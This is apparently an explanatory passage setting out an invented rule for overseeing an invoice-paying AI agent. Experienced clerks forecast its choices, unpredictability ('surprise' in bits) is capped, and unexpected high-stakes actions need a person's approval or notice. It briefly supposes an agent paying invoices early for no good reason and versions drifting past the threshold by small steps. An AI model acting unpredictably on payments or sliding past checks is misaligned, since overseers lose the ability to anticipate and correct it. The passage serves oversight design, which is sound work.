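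### A rule for a payments agent

An agent that only pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so this invented rule is part of a contract between a company and the agent's developer. For each invoice, the agent can pay now, pay on the due date, pay part of the amount, hold the invoice and ask a clerk, or reject it. An invoice is high-stakes if it is for more than €50,000, comes from a new supplier or follows a recent change in the supplier's bank details. The score stays proper because this definition depends on the situation, not on what the agent does.

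The forecasters are 20 clerks with at least a year's experience in accounts and two weeks of working with the agent. None of them works for the developer. The sample is 600 recent invoices that the developer hasn't seen, half of them high-stakes. Each clerk forecasts the agent's choice on 60 invoices, so every invoice gets two forecasts. For each invoice, the clerk sees the information the agent would have and gives each of the five actions a probability of at least 1 percent. The agent then chooses an action for each invoice in a copy of the payment system, with the settings it uses in real work.

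The average surprise must not exceed 1 bit for ordinary invoices or 0.65 bits for high-stakes ones. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be below the threshold, so the developer can't benefit from a small sample. The agent must also handle at least 97 percent of invoices correctly, as judged by independent accountants. The bank's software blocks any payment to changed bank details until a person confirms the new details by phone.

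Suppose that in 285 of the 300 high-stakes cases, the clerks gave an 80 percent chance to the action the current version took, and in the other 15 they gave it a 5 percent chance. The surprise is 0.32 bits in each of the 285 cases and 4.32 bits in each of the 15, so the average is 0.52 bits. A new version causes 30 of the large surprises instead of 15, but is easier to predict on ordinary invoices. In real use, 5 percent of invoices are high-stakes.

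| Average surprise (bits) | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High-stakes invoices | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Upper end of the interval for high-stakes invoices | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| All invoices, in their real proportions | 0.50 | 0.42 |

(The intervals treat each invoice as one independent observation. A real test should also allow for differences between clerks, which would widen them.)

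The new version has a better overall average but fails the high-stakes test. Under the rule, it may take over the ordinary invoices, where it comfortably meets the threshold. For high-stakes invoices, the company either keeps the current version or lets the new one make proposals for a clerk to approve. If 50 of the company's 1,000 daily invoices are high-stakes and each approval takes three minutes, the approvals take two and a half hours a day.

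Meanwhile, the independent accountants review the 30 surprising decisions. Suppose they find that the agent held a probably fraudulent invoice in 18 cases and paid early for no good reason in the other 12. The developer has to correct the early payments. The 18 holds were novel but useful, so the clerks study them and then forecast the corrected agent's decisions on 300 new high-stakes invoices. If the agent passes this test, the clerks' earlier forecasts were wrong mostly because they didn't know its methods, and the agent can work without approval.

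If the agent still fails only because it catches frauds that the clerks can't anticipate, the company can let it hold such invoices without approval, because a wrongly held invoice costs little. For any other unexpected choice, the agent must give notice and wait. If a tenth of the high-stakes decisions were still unexpected and all of those needed notice, the clerks would have five to review each day, which would take about 15 minutes. A model trained on the clerks' past forecasts could identify these decisions by flagging any action it gives less than a 5 percent chance, though testers would have to check how many it misses.

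The company should compare every version with the fixed threshold as well as with the version before it. An increase of 0.02 bits is too small to detect with 300 cases, but ten such increases in a row would raise the average from 0.52 to 0.72 bits, the same as the version that failed.
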